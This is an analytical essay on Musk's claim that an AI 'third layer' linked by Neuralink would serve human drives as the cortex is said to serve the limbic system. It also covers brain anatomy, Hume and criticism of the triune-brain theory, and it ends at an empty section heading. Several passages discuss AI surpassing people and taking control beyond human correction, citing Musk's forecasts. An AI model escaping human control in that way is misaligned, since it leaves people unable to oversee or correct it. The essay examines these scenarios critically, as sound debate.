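# AI as a third brain layer: would it serve human drives as the cortex is said to serve the limbic system?

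## The proposal and the background it needs

People have drives, such as hunger, fear and the wish for company. They use the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to perceive, plan and speak, and much of its activity goes towards satisfying those drives. The proposal is that people could gain a third layer, a digital one far more intelligent than the cortex, which would serve both the cortex and the drives.

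Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, the entrepreneur behind Tesla and SpaceX, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. Musk expects artificial intelligence to surpass people by a wide margin, and he would rather see them joined to it than left beside it. His ground for hope is a comparison with the brain as it already is, in which a clever cortex gets along with a much simpler limbic system. (That is a traditional label for deeper structures long credited with emotion and drives; neuroscientists dispute whether they form a system at all.)

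Whether AI would work for human drives depends largely on what "work for" means. One part of a mind can serve another by result, if its activity tends to satisfy the other's drives; by training, if it learns what to pursue from the other's signals; or by command, if the other can stop or redirect it. Any of these relations can hold without the other two.

### Who has made the case, and when

The fullest early account is Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published on his blog, Wait But Why, in 2017 after he interviewed Musk. It runs to some 38,000 words and describes an array of electrodes that would link a person's whole brain to a customised AI system in the cloud. As Urban explains it, the digital layer is not the array but the information that would flow through it, which the person would come to experience as their own thinking. Musk told Urban that such an AI would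 relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, and complained that typing with two thumbs on a phone is far too slow a way to communicate with one. When Urban pointed out that a computer would still think much faster than a person, Musk conceded that a better link would not solve every problem and called it "directionally correct".

In 2018 Elon Musk told the programme "Axios on HBO" that Neuralink's long-term aim was a symbiosis with artificial intelligence. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he thought the necessary link between electrodes and neurons was about a decade away, and said that phones, computers and watches already amount to a digital third layer. In undated remarks on the quotation site organism.earth, most likely from his September 2018 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Musk describes the cortex as mostly serving the limbic system, and a merger with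 AI as the best case.

In *Elon Musk*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk argued that because the cortex and the limbic system coexist despite their large difference in intelligence, there is some room for optimism that a digital superintelligence could coexist with both. He said Neuralink would first treat injuries and diseases of the brain and spinal cord, and a third layer might follow over time. When Fridman asked whether the company could really make a merger possible, Musk put the chance at "above zero percent" and joked that it might have started at one in a million and be improving.

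Musk discussed the layered mind again with Fridman in August 2024. *Limbic–cortex model*, an entry in muskwiki, an anonymous wiki about his ideas, paraphrases him as using it this time to explain his own discipline and a way of doing engineering, as well as human behaviour in general.

Musk's more recent forecasts are hard to reconcile with the proposal. In *Elon Musk on AI*, an interview The Economist published in July 2026, he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and people to lose control within ten. Fear of that outcome was always his reason for wanting a merger. But if people are no longer in control, a digital layer could hardly serve them by following their commands. It might still look after them, as a good zoo looks after its animals, but Musk's own comparison promised more than that.

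### The parts of the brain, and one lunch

Someone at a desk decides, around noon, to go out and eat. Her stomach has emptied, and her blood carries more of a hormone that rises before meals. Neurons respond to it in the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain that monitors the body's state and regulates hunger, thirst, temperature, sex and sleep. Other signals from the gut arrive through the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and regulates breathing and heart rate. As far as anyone knows, neither structure stores the locations of nearby places to eat.

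For that, she relies on the hippocampus, a curled structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe that people need to form new memories of events and to find their way around. The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of cells just in front of it, helps to link sights, smells and places with good or bad outcomes. If the fish from one counter made her ill last month, seeing its sign may put her off before she works out why.

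She uses her cortex to read the clock, weigh the queue against a meeting at one, and picture the alternatives. The striatum, a large group of cells beneath the cortex, receives signals from nearly all of the cortex and helps select one action from several. It also helps form habits, so on most days she walks to the usual place with little deliberation. Commands for the walk travel from the motor cortex, a strip across the top of the brain, down the spinal cord to her legs. When she eats, circuits in the brainstem time the chewing and swallowing. As her stomach fills, signals go up to the brainstem and the hypothalamus, and her hunger fades.

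The real process is less orderly. All these parts are active at once, most of them send signals in both directions, and the smell of bread may start the hunger rather than follow it. She might also decide to skip lunch. The example does support service by result, in that she used her cortex to find a meal, and the meal ended a state that the hypothalamus helped to produce. It doesn't show whether the hypothalamus controlled the cortex in any stronger sense.

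The brain's parts differ greatly in mass and number of neurons. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published cell counts from the brains of four men, which put the total at about 86 billion neurons. The cortex and the white matter under it made up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but held 19 per cent of its neurons, about 16 billion. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head, held about 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the mass. The rest of the brain, including the hypothalamus, brainstem and striatum, held less than 1 per cent of the neurons.

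The cortex has more than twenty times as many neurons as all of those deeper structures together, and the hypothalamus, which is one of them, weighs only a few grams. Musk has roughly this disproportion in mind when he contrasts a clever part with a simple one. But neuron counts are a poor measure of cleverness. The cerebellum has four times as many neurons as the cortex, and its best-known function is to coordinate movement.

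### Learning from reward

The woman at the desk came to favour one lunch counter by learning from reward, which means changing what one does based on how outcomes compare with what one expected.

Suppose she tries a new noodle bar without much hope and eats very well. Because the meal was better than she expected, she becomes more likely to go again, and next time she expects more. If the second meal is just as good, it matches her new expectation and changes very little. If the third is poor, she expects less and becomes less likely to go a fourth time. Over many lunches, her expectation settles close to how good the food usually is. She also learns to anticipate a good meal from earlier signs. At first she recognizes it by the taste, later by the smell from the street, and eventually as soon as she decides to turn left out of the office.

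"Reward" here means any signal that strengthens the behaviour that led to it, which is not quite the same as pleasure. Engineers use the same scheme, called reinforcement learning, to train computer programs. A programmer writes a rule that scores outcomes, and a training procedure then changes the program so that high scores become more frequent.

The source of the reward can be much simpler than the learner. The designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose progress alarmed Musk in 2017, trained it partly on games it played against itself, and the reward in those games depended only on whether it won. The rule for deciding who has won at Go is short, and nobody would call it intelligent, but it helped AlphaGo learn to beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five.

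This makes service by training less mysterious. If the brain has a scoring rule as simple as "food is good when the body is short of fuel", a large and flexible cortex could learn from it how to read menus and keep a job. Whether the brain works this way is an empirical question. Training a system also doesn't by itself give the power to command it; the rule that scored AlphaGo's games, for example, could not stop a game.

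### What a brain implant does today

A brain-computer interface records from the brain or stimulates it, and exchanges signals with a computer. Neuralink's implant, the N1, records brain activity. According to Infobae's *Los chips Neuralink de Elon Musk permiten manejar sillas de ruedas* (2026), it is a disc about 23 millimetres across, with 1,024 electrodes on more than 100 threads, each finer than a hair. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, where people who cannot move their limbs still produce activity when they try to. The electrodes pick up that activity, and a machine-learning model translates it into commands for a computer.

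Neuralink announced that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies by 25 November 2026, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company had counted 26 recipients in June. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* independently confirms part of the total, listing seven people who had their operations at the London centre between October and December 2025. Neuralink also announced in November that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing on which a company can base a request to sell a device. The first candidates are people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells for voluntary movement. The implant is still experimental and is not for sale.

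Participants learn to use the implant by imagining hand movements that move a cursor on a screen. According to the company's account in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. Some have typed at up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. One participant has fed himself with a robotic arm, another makes digital art, and a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. In Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6*, a man playing a video game imagines tapping his ring finger to press one button and sliding his hand to lift an aeroplane's nose.

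According to the same Neuralink report, an able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), and several participants have reached that range. This is an enormous gain for someone who used to tap at a tablet with a stick held in the mouth, but it is about the same access to a computer that most people already have.

Neuralink's implants have performed unevenly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported Musk's estimate, from his August 2024 interview with Fridman, that only about 400 of the second recipient's electrodes were giving signals. The first recipient had fared worse after some of his threads pulled back. Neuralink says it has since obtained better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants.

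The device serves the user by carrying out commands. In the wheelchair tests that Infobae describes, a participant steers by moving a virtual cursor, and the chair goes faster the further the cursor is from the centre. When the participant's concentration lapses, the cursor drifts back to the centre and the chair rolls to a stop. The decoding software learns which pattern of brain activity goes with which intended movement, but it has no goals to pursue on the user's behalf.

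Devices that restore communication by speech work similarly. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, takes part in BrainGate2, a trial unconnected with Neuralink, and wrote about it with the researcher Nicholas Card. They explain that he composes text by attempting to speak and to move a cursor, and that four small arrays in his motor cortex register the attempts. For speech, too, the device detects intended movement, in this case of the mouth. Libnanews' *Neuralink* cautions that moving a pointer in this way does not amount to reading thoughts in general. Neuralink is also working on an implant called Blindsight that would send sensory signals the other way, into the brain, to give blind people some sight. It had not begun human tests by late 2026.

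For Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, the AI is the decoder that turns his intentions into cursor movements. To ask a chatbot a question, he moves the cursor to the chat window and types. Some descriptions go well beyond this. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Arbaugh, presents him as a man with artificial intelligence fused into his brain, while other people have only a chat window.

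## The argument, premise by premise

No implant in use today connects a person to an AI with its own goals, so nobody can yet observe how a third layer would behave. The argument that it would be benign is based on the brain people already have. Musk has made this argument most fully in two conversations with Fridman, almost five years apart.

### The passages from 2019 and 2024

In 2019, Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans have a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it. The monkey brain is the limbic system, which he takes to be the source of impulses, and the computer is the cortex. He said "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", although one would expect the opposite. On his account, the limbic system doesn't understand what the cortex is doing. It just gets hungry, tired or angry and passes the impulse to the cortex, which works out how to satisfy it. His main example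 was sex. He said people put a huge amount of thought into having it even when they don't intend to have children, because it makes the limbic system happy.

Later in the conversation, he said that people like having both layers and that he had yet to meet anyone who wanted to delete either. Since two such unequal parts work together well, he saw "room for optimism" that a far smarter third layer could perhaps work with them too.

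In August 2024 Fridman asked him what use a superintelligent species would have for humans. Musk's answer, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, was that humans might be a "source of will". The limbic system supplies the impulse to do something, the cortex takes it up, and the cortex hands part of the job to computers. He offered dating apps as an instance of the whole chain, with gigawatts of computing power helping people to look for sex. An AI "in a benign scenario", he suggested, might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy. (Fridman objected that there is more to human will than the limbic system.)

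Musk was making a different claim each time. In 2019 he hoped for coexistence, and two neighbours can coexist without either working for the other. In 2024 he described an AI that works for people, but the words "in a benign scenario" make this a description of what would happen if things went well. They give no reason to expect that things will. The reason comes from 2019 and the more ambitious conclusion from 2024. Put together, they make this argument:

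1. The cortex is far more capable than the limbic system.
2. The cortex nevertheless serves the limbic system.
3. Whatever secures that service would also hold between a digital layer and a person.
4. A larger gap in capability would not break it.

Therefore, a digital layer would stay subordinate to the person.

Musk states that the cortex is more capable than the limbic system and serves it. He assumes, without giving a reason in either conversation, that the same arrangement would hold for a digital layer, even with a much wider gap in capability. He also hedges the conclusion, with "perhaps" in 2019 and "might" in 2024, so it would be unfair to treat the argument as if he meant it as a proof.

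Few people would dispute that the cortex is more capable than the limbic system, if that means better at planning, language and prediction. (It is no better than the hypothalamus at keeping the body at 37 degrees, but that kind of skill is not why people worry about superintelligence.) Whether the cortex serves the limbic system is harder to say, and the claim is easy to get backwards. In Brown's account of the 2019 interview, *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain*, the cortex tries to control the limbic system. This is the opposite of Musk's view and would lead to the opposite conclusion, because if the cleverer layer controls the simpler one, a digital layer should end up controlling both of the others. The mistake is understandable, since people restrain their impulses every day.

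### A hungry man on a diet

Musk describes the relation between the layers in several ways, as if they were interchangeable. He says that the cortex tries to make the limbic system happy and is in service to it, and that the limbic system steers the cortex, controls it and, in his remarks on organism.earth, is in charge. But making someone happy is different from taking orders from them, as an ordinary case of self-restraint shows.

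A man on a diet lies awake at eleven at night, hungry after a small supper. There is cold pizza in the fridge, but he stays in bed.

Service *by result* requires only that his cortex tend to satisfy his drives. Tonight he is staying hungry because of a plan he used his cortex to make, but a tendency allows for exceptions, and he will eat breakfast. He may also be dieting because a doctor frightened him or because he hopes to find a girlfriend. In either case, he is neglecting one drive to serve another.

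That defence is reasonable, but it can make the claim impossible to test. If eating the pizza counts as serving hunger and leaving it counts as serving fear, nothing the man does could show that his cortex isn't serving his drives. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to say in advance which drives count and over what period. For instance, a test could check whether people's plans keep them fed, watered and rested over a month. Where food and shelter are available, they mostly do, and in that modest sense the cortex serves the drives by result.

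Service *by training* depends on whether the man's drives taught him what to pursue. Suppose that praise felt good to him as a boy, for innate reasons, and that years of it taught him to care about his looks. His drives would then have trained him into the plan that now leaves his hunger unsatisfied. To establish this, we would have to find out how a brain acquires its goals, because he would lie in bed just the same if his resolve had some other origin. Musk does not discuss this kind of learning in either passage, although it may be the best support for his comparison.

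As for service *by command*, the man's hunger can redirect his thoughts. He tries to prepare for tomorrow's meeting and finds himself thinking about pizza. But hunger hasn't got him out of bed, and he can restrain it too. If he throws the pizza away in the morning, he will have used his cortex to frustrate a hunger he hasn't yet felt. So hunger has considerable power over his attention but less reliable power over his actions. At least on nights when he keeps to his diet, that falls well short of a dumb thing controlling a smart thing.

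When Musk says "controls", he is claiming command. But his evidence, the amount of thought people devote to sex, supports service by result at most. It shows what people think about, but not whether the limbic system could stop them from thinking about something else.

The difference matters for the conclusion because a subordinate normally takes orders. If only service by result carried over from the brain to AI, people could have a digital layer that gave them what they wanted but that they could not switch off. Musk, who no longer expects people to stay in control of AI, now seems to foresee something close to this. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years* reports that he thinks the most likely future is one in which anyone can have anything they can think of.

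### Would anyone delete a layer?

Musk's remark that nobody he has met wants to delete either layer describes what whole people want, not whether the arrangement suits each layer. When a woman says she would like to keep both her appetite and her intellect, her answer depends on both layers, and chiefly on the limbic system if Musk is right that it is in charge. If her drives steer her thinking, she would presumably want to keep them however well or badly they served her.

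The cortex has also had little ability to remove human drives. Nobody can get rid of hunger by deciding to, and a surgeon who destroyed the circuits for it would endanger the patient's life. Tools that alter a drive directly, such as drugs that blunt appetite, are a partial exception. But because people mostly can't remove their drives, the fact that they still have them is weak evidence that they would choose to keep them.

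Unlike the cortex, a digital layer might run on computers that kept working after the person died, and it might be able to cut its connection to the brain. Musk also expects the vast majority of a merged person's intelligence to be digital. If someone asked such a person whether to keep the limbic system, the digital layer would presumably do most of the thinking behind the answer. People's fondness for their appetites today is therefore a poor guide to what that answer would be.

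### Hume on reason and the passions

Philosophers described thought as serving desire long before anyone could locate either in the brain. David Hume wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (*Treatise of Human Nature*, book 2, part 3, section 3) that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires, aversions and emotions of every kind.

Hume begins by saying that reasoning can either work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts, and without some such wish the total would not move him to act. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to our actions if we care about neither. Reason can therefore direct an impulse but cannot start one. From this Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only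 a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one.

He adds that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false. We can call it unreasonable only if it depends on a mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he learns that it isn't. But Hume holds that a man who has all his facts right is not being unreasonable if he prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger.

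In Hume's view, the man on a diet is not a counterexample, because he resists his hunger with another passion rather than with reason. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) introduces Hume with a similar case, in which a person's desire for an unhealthy slice of cake seems to conflict with their reason, and explains that Hume denies that reason and desire conflict in this way. Some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are calm, and people mistake them for reason because they cause so little agitation. When we credit the dieter with strength of mind, we mean that his calm passions have prevailed over his violent ones. Hume observes that nobody manages this every time.

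Hume's claim resembles Musk's account, but it is about motivation and doesn't require brain layers. If the love of life turned out to depend on the cortex, Hume's argument would be unaffected, but the cortex would then be a source of drives as well as serving them. And an experiment in which the limbic system overrode the cortex would not show that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reason as Hume conceives it is also much less dangerous than Musk's cortex, because it has no desires and so no motive to rebel. The cortex is tissue with many functions, and we can't assume that wanting things isn't one of them. The same caution applies to an AI that pursues goals.

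Hume lends some support to Musk's phrase "source of will". If reasoning supplies no aims, then a machine that only reasoned would have to get its aims from elsewhere, but not necessarily from a human limbic system. AlphaGo's designers gave it the aim of winning at Go, which isn't a limbic drive like hunger. Musk has picked an aim for his own AI too. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the mission of his company xAI, to understand the universe, was the best goal he could think of for a good future, and that he hoped its chatbot, Grok, would adhere to it. If Grok did, it would already have a purpose and wouldn't need one from a human limbic system.

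### From the brain to a digital layer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support a further similarity. Musk's accepted similarity is that a more capable part would be joined to a less capable one, and his further similarity is that the more capable part would serve the other. He never says what makes the cortex serve the limbic system, so it is hard to tell whether the same thing would make a digital layer serve us.

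Suppose a woman's accountant knows far more about tax than she does and has never cheated her. She is about to move to a much cleverer accountant and expects the same honesty. Whether she should expect it depends on why the first one was honest. If he was honest because he is her brother, the new one has no such reason. If he was honest because she checks his figures every year, she can check the new accountant's figures too, but a clever enough accountant could get false ones past her. If he was an honest man by character, his honesty had little to do with his cleverness, and she needs to find out whether the new accountant is honest too.

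The cortex may have biological counterparts of all these reasons. It grows from the same genes as the limbic system, depends on the same heart and dies when the body does. A digital layer in a data centre would lack those ties. If the limbic system controls the cortex through some kind of check, that check might fail against something much cleverer than a cortex. If the cortex has simply learned to pursue what the drives reward, then whether a digital layer would serve those drives depends on what it has learned to pursue.

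A wider gap would not necessarily defeat the argument. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to Hume's separation of reason from morality, though the thesis is narrower in scope. If Bostrom is right, becoming more intelligent would not by itself make a digital layer stop caring about people, or make an indifferent one start. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and does not estimate how likely engineers are to produce any of them.

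Musk himself now criticizes the assumption that a wider gap would make no difference. He told Patel that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of it. In July 2026 he told The Economist that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of something so much more intelligent than they are. According to Futurism, he has also posted that AI will "one-shot" the human limbic system, gaming slang for defeating an opponent with a single blow.

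The chimpanzee comparison conflicts with Musk's older argument. If the less intelligent party can never be in charge, then the limbic system can't be in charge of the cortex, and "the dumb thing controls the smart thing" is false. Musk can keep both claims only if the limbic system has some hold on the cortex that chimpanzees lack over people. This is quite plausible, since nerve fibres connect the limbic system to the cortex and nothing similar connects chimpanzees to human brains. But then the hopeful part of the argument depends entirely on what the hold is and whether anyone could give people the same hold over a machine.

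In the conversation with Patel, Musk gave a different reason for hope. He said that an AI bent on understanding the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel pointed out that humans also try to understand the universe and have not expanded chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people have at least set aside protected zones for them. Even if he is right, such an AI would keep people around to satisfy its own curiosity, which is nearly the opposite of a cortex working to satisfy the limbic system's hunger.

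### Possible, likely or designed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people use analogies to give conclusions very different degrees of support. Musk might mean his comparison to show that a digital layer could serve people, that it probably would, or that engineers could build one that did.

A single example can be strong evidence that something is possible. If the cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system and still serves it, then greater intelligence does not always put an end to service. Some fears about AI rest on the assumption that it does. The argument must still show that nothing peculiar to a digital layer rules the arrangement out, and the example supports only the kind of service that the cortex actually gives. But the conclusion is worded cautiously, with "room for optimism" and "perhaps", so it hardly needs more support than this.

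Likelihood is much harder to establish. The brain is one case, shaped by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years. Animals whose cleverness did not help them survive and breed left few descendants, so the brains we can examine today all come from long lines of successes. AI has no such history. Calling a benign digital layer likely would require evidence that the methods companies use to build AI tend to produce systems that serve human drives in the way the cortex is said to serve the limbic system. One would also have to count the cases that turned out differently, including the chimpanzees.

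Even if very few possible AI systems would serve human drives, engineers might still be able to design one that does. Railway bridges exist even though very few arrangements of steel will carry a train across a river. The engineers would need to know what keeps one layer of the brain serving another, build something that does the same job in a machine, and test whether it still works as the machine becomes more capable than the people testing it.

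Musk himself proposes a faster connection, preferably in place before superintelligence arrives. In the 2024 conversation with Fridman, he estimated that a person conveys less than one bit per second averaged over a day, reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many words or symbols. An AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He said even a benign AI would get bored waiting, and that for it the conversation would be like talking to a tree. He thought Neuralink might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in about five years.

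That would make the AI much easier to use. But nothing in Musk's account of the brain suggests that the cortex serves the limbic system because communication between them is fast. He says the limbic system understands nothing of what the cortex does and conveys little more than that it is hungry or tired, yet the cortex does an enormous amount of work for it. If he is right, a very crude message is enough when the recipient is already disposed to act on it, and people can send an AI a crude message today by typing.

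## The triune brain and the limbic system

Musk's idea that a newer, cleverer brain sits on top of an older, simpler one goes back mainly to Paul MacLean, an American physician and neuroscientist. From the 1960s onwards, MacLean argued that people have three brains in one, which evolution added in sequence. He called this the triune brain. Specialists who compare the brains of different animals had largely abandoned the theory by about 2000. MacLean also coined the term "limbic system", which quite a few neuroscientists would like to abandon too. Musk's argument needs only some of MacLean's claims, so how much it is weakened depends on which claims were wrong.

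### From a border to a system

"Limbic" comes from the Latin word for a border. Rolls writes in *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system* (2013) that the physician Thomas Willis introduced the term in 1664 for a rim of cortex around the brainstem. In 1878 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a "great limbic lobe". He thought all mammals shared it, and he connected it mainly with smell. According to *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion*, the lobe included the cingulate gyrus (a long fold on the inner face of each hemisphere), the hippocampus, and the fold that covers the hippocampus, all of which are types of cortex.

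In 1937, the American anatomist James Papez made Broca's lobe the basis of a theory of emotion. He proposed that emotions depend on a loop in which signals travel from the hippocampus to the hypothalamus, then through the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) to the cingulate cortex, and back to the hippocampus. A thought could start the loop through the hippocampus, or a sensation from the body could start it through the hypothalamus. Papez believed that people experience an emotion when the signals reach the cingulate cortex. Part of his evidence came from rabies, which causes anxiety and fits of rage or terror and seemed to attack the hippocampus. But rabies also seemed to attack the cerebellum, so it was weak evidence about the hippocampus in particular.

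MacLean took up Papez's idea in Boston in the late 1940s. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, describes MacLean's fascination with epileptic patients who reported strange mixtures of emotion and bodily sensation. He combined Papez's loop with structures that the neurologist Paul Yakovlev had linked to emotion in 1948, including the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the cortex just above the eyes. He first called the result the visceral brain, and from 1952 the limbic system.

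In his early theory, MacLean thought that the hypothalamus was important for expressing emotion but that only the cortex was capable of fully conscious emotional experience. He paid particular attention to the cingulate and orbitofrontal regions. So when he named the limbic system, he was contrasting it with the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, and he counted some of the rest of the cortex as limbic. Musk instead contrasts the limbic system with the cortex as a whole.

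### Three brains in one

In the 1960s MacLean made the limbic system the middle layer of a larger scheme, which he set out at length in his 1990 book *The Triune Brain in Evolution*. Two recent summaries, in *Art therapy and neuroscience* and *Psychoanalysis and Affective Neuroscience*, describe what each layer contains roughly as follows.

| MacLean's layer | Main parts | Behaviour he credited to it |
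|---|---|---|
| Reptilian | Basal ganglia (a group of deep structures that includes the striatum) and parts of the brainstem | Instinct and routine: marking territory, challenging rivals, courtship, submission |
| Paleomammalian ("old mammal") | Limbic system | Maternal care, vocal communication, play |
| Neomammalian ("new mammal") | Neocortex and thalamus | Perception, thought, language |

MacLean suggested thinking of the layers as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time (quoted in Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022, *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*). He also thought each layer had its own subjectivity.

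The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the triune brain in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which won a Pulitzer Prize. McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* holds him partly responsible for the belief that everyone has a reptile brain, and sums up the popular picture as a crocodile, a mouse and a human fighting for control of one body. Popular writers usually hope the human will win. Musk uses a similar picture but thinks the layers cooperate, with the most intelligent one serving a simpler one. A diagram of three layers fits either account, because it shows where the parts are but not which one is in control.

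Musk also changes MacLean's layers. He leaves out the bottom one, so his digital layer comes third, where MacLean put the neocortex. He gives reptiles the limbic layer, which MacLean reserved for mammals, and on this point Musk is closer to the truth. He also told Fridman that people have a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it, but monkeys have a large neocortex and, in MacLean's scheme, all three brains.

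### Why evolution did not work in layers

Steffen and colleagues object that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, and that species differ mainly in how large and elaborate each region is. They compare this to an elephant's trunk, which evolved from an ordinary snout rather than being added on top of one. In the same way, they argue, a human brain is not a reptile's brain with extra parts on it. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen had made the case against layers to psychologists in 2020, in a paper called *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*.

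The supposedly reptilian layer is much older than reptiles. MacLean called it reptilian because biologists in the 1960s mistakenly believed that the forebrains of reptiles and birds consisted mostly of basal ganglia. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, even the earliest jawed fish had basal ganglia. Every living group of vertebrates has them, so the common ancestor of those groups, which lived more than 500 million years ago, probably had them too.

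The limbic structures did not first appear in mammals either. *Evolutionary development of the amygdaloid complex* reports an amygdala in all four-limbed vertebrates, in the same part of the brain and with similar connections to the hypothalamus. Amphibians also have a recognizable hippocampus, according to Rolls's *Limbic Structures, Emotion, and Memory* (2017). MacLean's list of behaviours is as flawed as his anatomy, since many reptiles and nearly all birds look after their young.

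The neocortex is MacLean's best case for a new layer, because only mammals have one in the strict sense, a sheet with six layers of cells. But it develops from the pallium, the roof of the embryonic forebrain, and reptiles and birds have a pallium too. Part of theirs corresponds to the mammalian neocortex, although in reptiles it usually has three layers of cells instead of six. Anatomists had recognized this correspondence by about 1970, while MacLean was still developing his theory. Animals can also do a good deal without a six-layered neocortex. New Caledonian crows, for example, make tools.

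The earliest mammals already had a neocortex, and their ancestors already had a pallium. So the middle stage of MacLean's sequence, an animal with a reptilian brain and a limbic system but no counterpart of the neocortex, never existed.

Treating living reptiles as a model of our ancestors is also misleading. The ancestors of mammals and those of living reptiles split more than 300 million years ago, and both lines have kept changing since. Even old structures deep in the human brain have changed. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports cell groups that its researchers did not find in other species, along with differences between individuals and between the left and right sides. This evidence comes from only a few small structures, and the human brainstem still regulates breathing much as a dog's does.

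Steffen and colleagues also object that the parts of the brain do not work independently. During an emotional response, for instance, the amygdala is active, but so are areas of the cortex and the brainstem. This is a good reply to the crocodile and the mouse. It is less clearly a reply to MacLean, who called his computers interconnected, and *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* reads him as describing three brains that cooperate. A defender of MacLean could therefore accept that the layers are always in contact, but not that they never arose as layers.

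### What belongs to the limbic system?

The limbic system might be a real unit with a definite job even if the account of how it evolved is wrong. William Harvey knew nothing about the heart's evolution when he worked out in the seventeenth century that it pumps blood around the body.

It is hard to say which structures make up the limbic system. LeDoux, in *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (2000), observed that after half a century of debate there were still no agreed criteria for deciding. Researchers had extended the system from MacLean's original list into the midbrain and even parts of the neocortex. LeDoux had already suggested abandoning the concept, as had Rolf Kötter and Niels Meyer in 1992. *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2022 review, says that consensus is still lacking and lists the cingulate gyrus, hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus, amygdala, hypothalamus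 and nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) as the structures most often included. Duke University's *Anatomy of the Limbic Forebrain* adds parts of the prefrontal cortex and thalamus, and treats the hippocampus as a doubtful member.

The hypothalamus is the most awkward case for Musk's argument, because it does so much to produce the hunger he talks about. The 2022 review includes it in the limbic system, while Rolls describes it only as closely connected to limbic structures. *Moral engine model*, a 2026 paper that still builds on MacLean's scheme, expands the three brains to four (the Shark, Dragon, Wolf and Angel Brains) and puts the hypothalamus in the Shark Brain. If the hypothalamus is not part of the limbic system, then the cortex mostly serves something other than the limbic system when it helps a hungry person find food.

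MacLean thought the parts of the limbic system shared a function, which was emotion, with its close ties to the heart, gut and other organs. But How Emotions Are Made's *Criticisms of the limbic system concept* replies that an animal uses its senses, past experience and muscles to keep its body going, so nearly everything in the brain contributes. The psychologist Karl Pribram remarked that one could call the whole brain visceral in this sense. Some supposed parts of the system also have little to do with emotion. McGill University's *The Quest for the "Emotional Brain"* reports that many experiments have found only a loose connection between the system as a whole and emotional responses. Some parts of the brainstem, which most lists leave out, do much more to regulate how the body reacts.

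The hippocampus was the first major problem for MacLean's theory. He had put it at the centre of the limbic system and thought its structure too primitive to be of much use for cognition. In 1957 the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described patients who had lost much of the hippocampus on both sides. The best known of them, H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events, which showed that the hippocampus was essential for memory, a cognitive function.

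Rolls argues on this basis that there are at least two limbic systems. One, which includes the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, links sights, sounds and smells to things that are rewarding or painful in themselves, such as a taste or a burn. The other, which includes the hippocampus, stores what was where on a particular occasion, so that part of the scene can later bring back the rest. The two do different kinds of computation, and in his view they operate independently except when an emotion is part of what someone remembers. For example, a woman who remembers a bad meal may recall the restaurant through the hippocampal system and her disgust through the other.

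LeDoux also complains that researchers have used the limbic theory in a way that protects it from evidence. If a brain scan shows a limbic area active during an emotional task, they say this is because limbic areas handle emotion. If the same area is active during a purely intellectual task, they often suppose that the task had some emotional undertone. Musk's claim that the cortex serves the drives could be protected from evidence in the same way, as the case of the man on a diet showed.

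### Wanting things with the cortex

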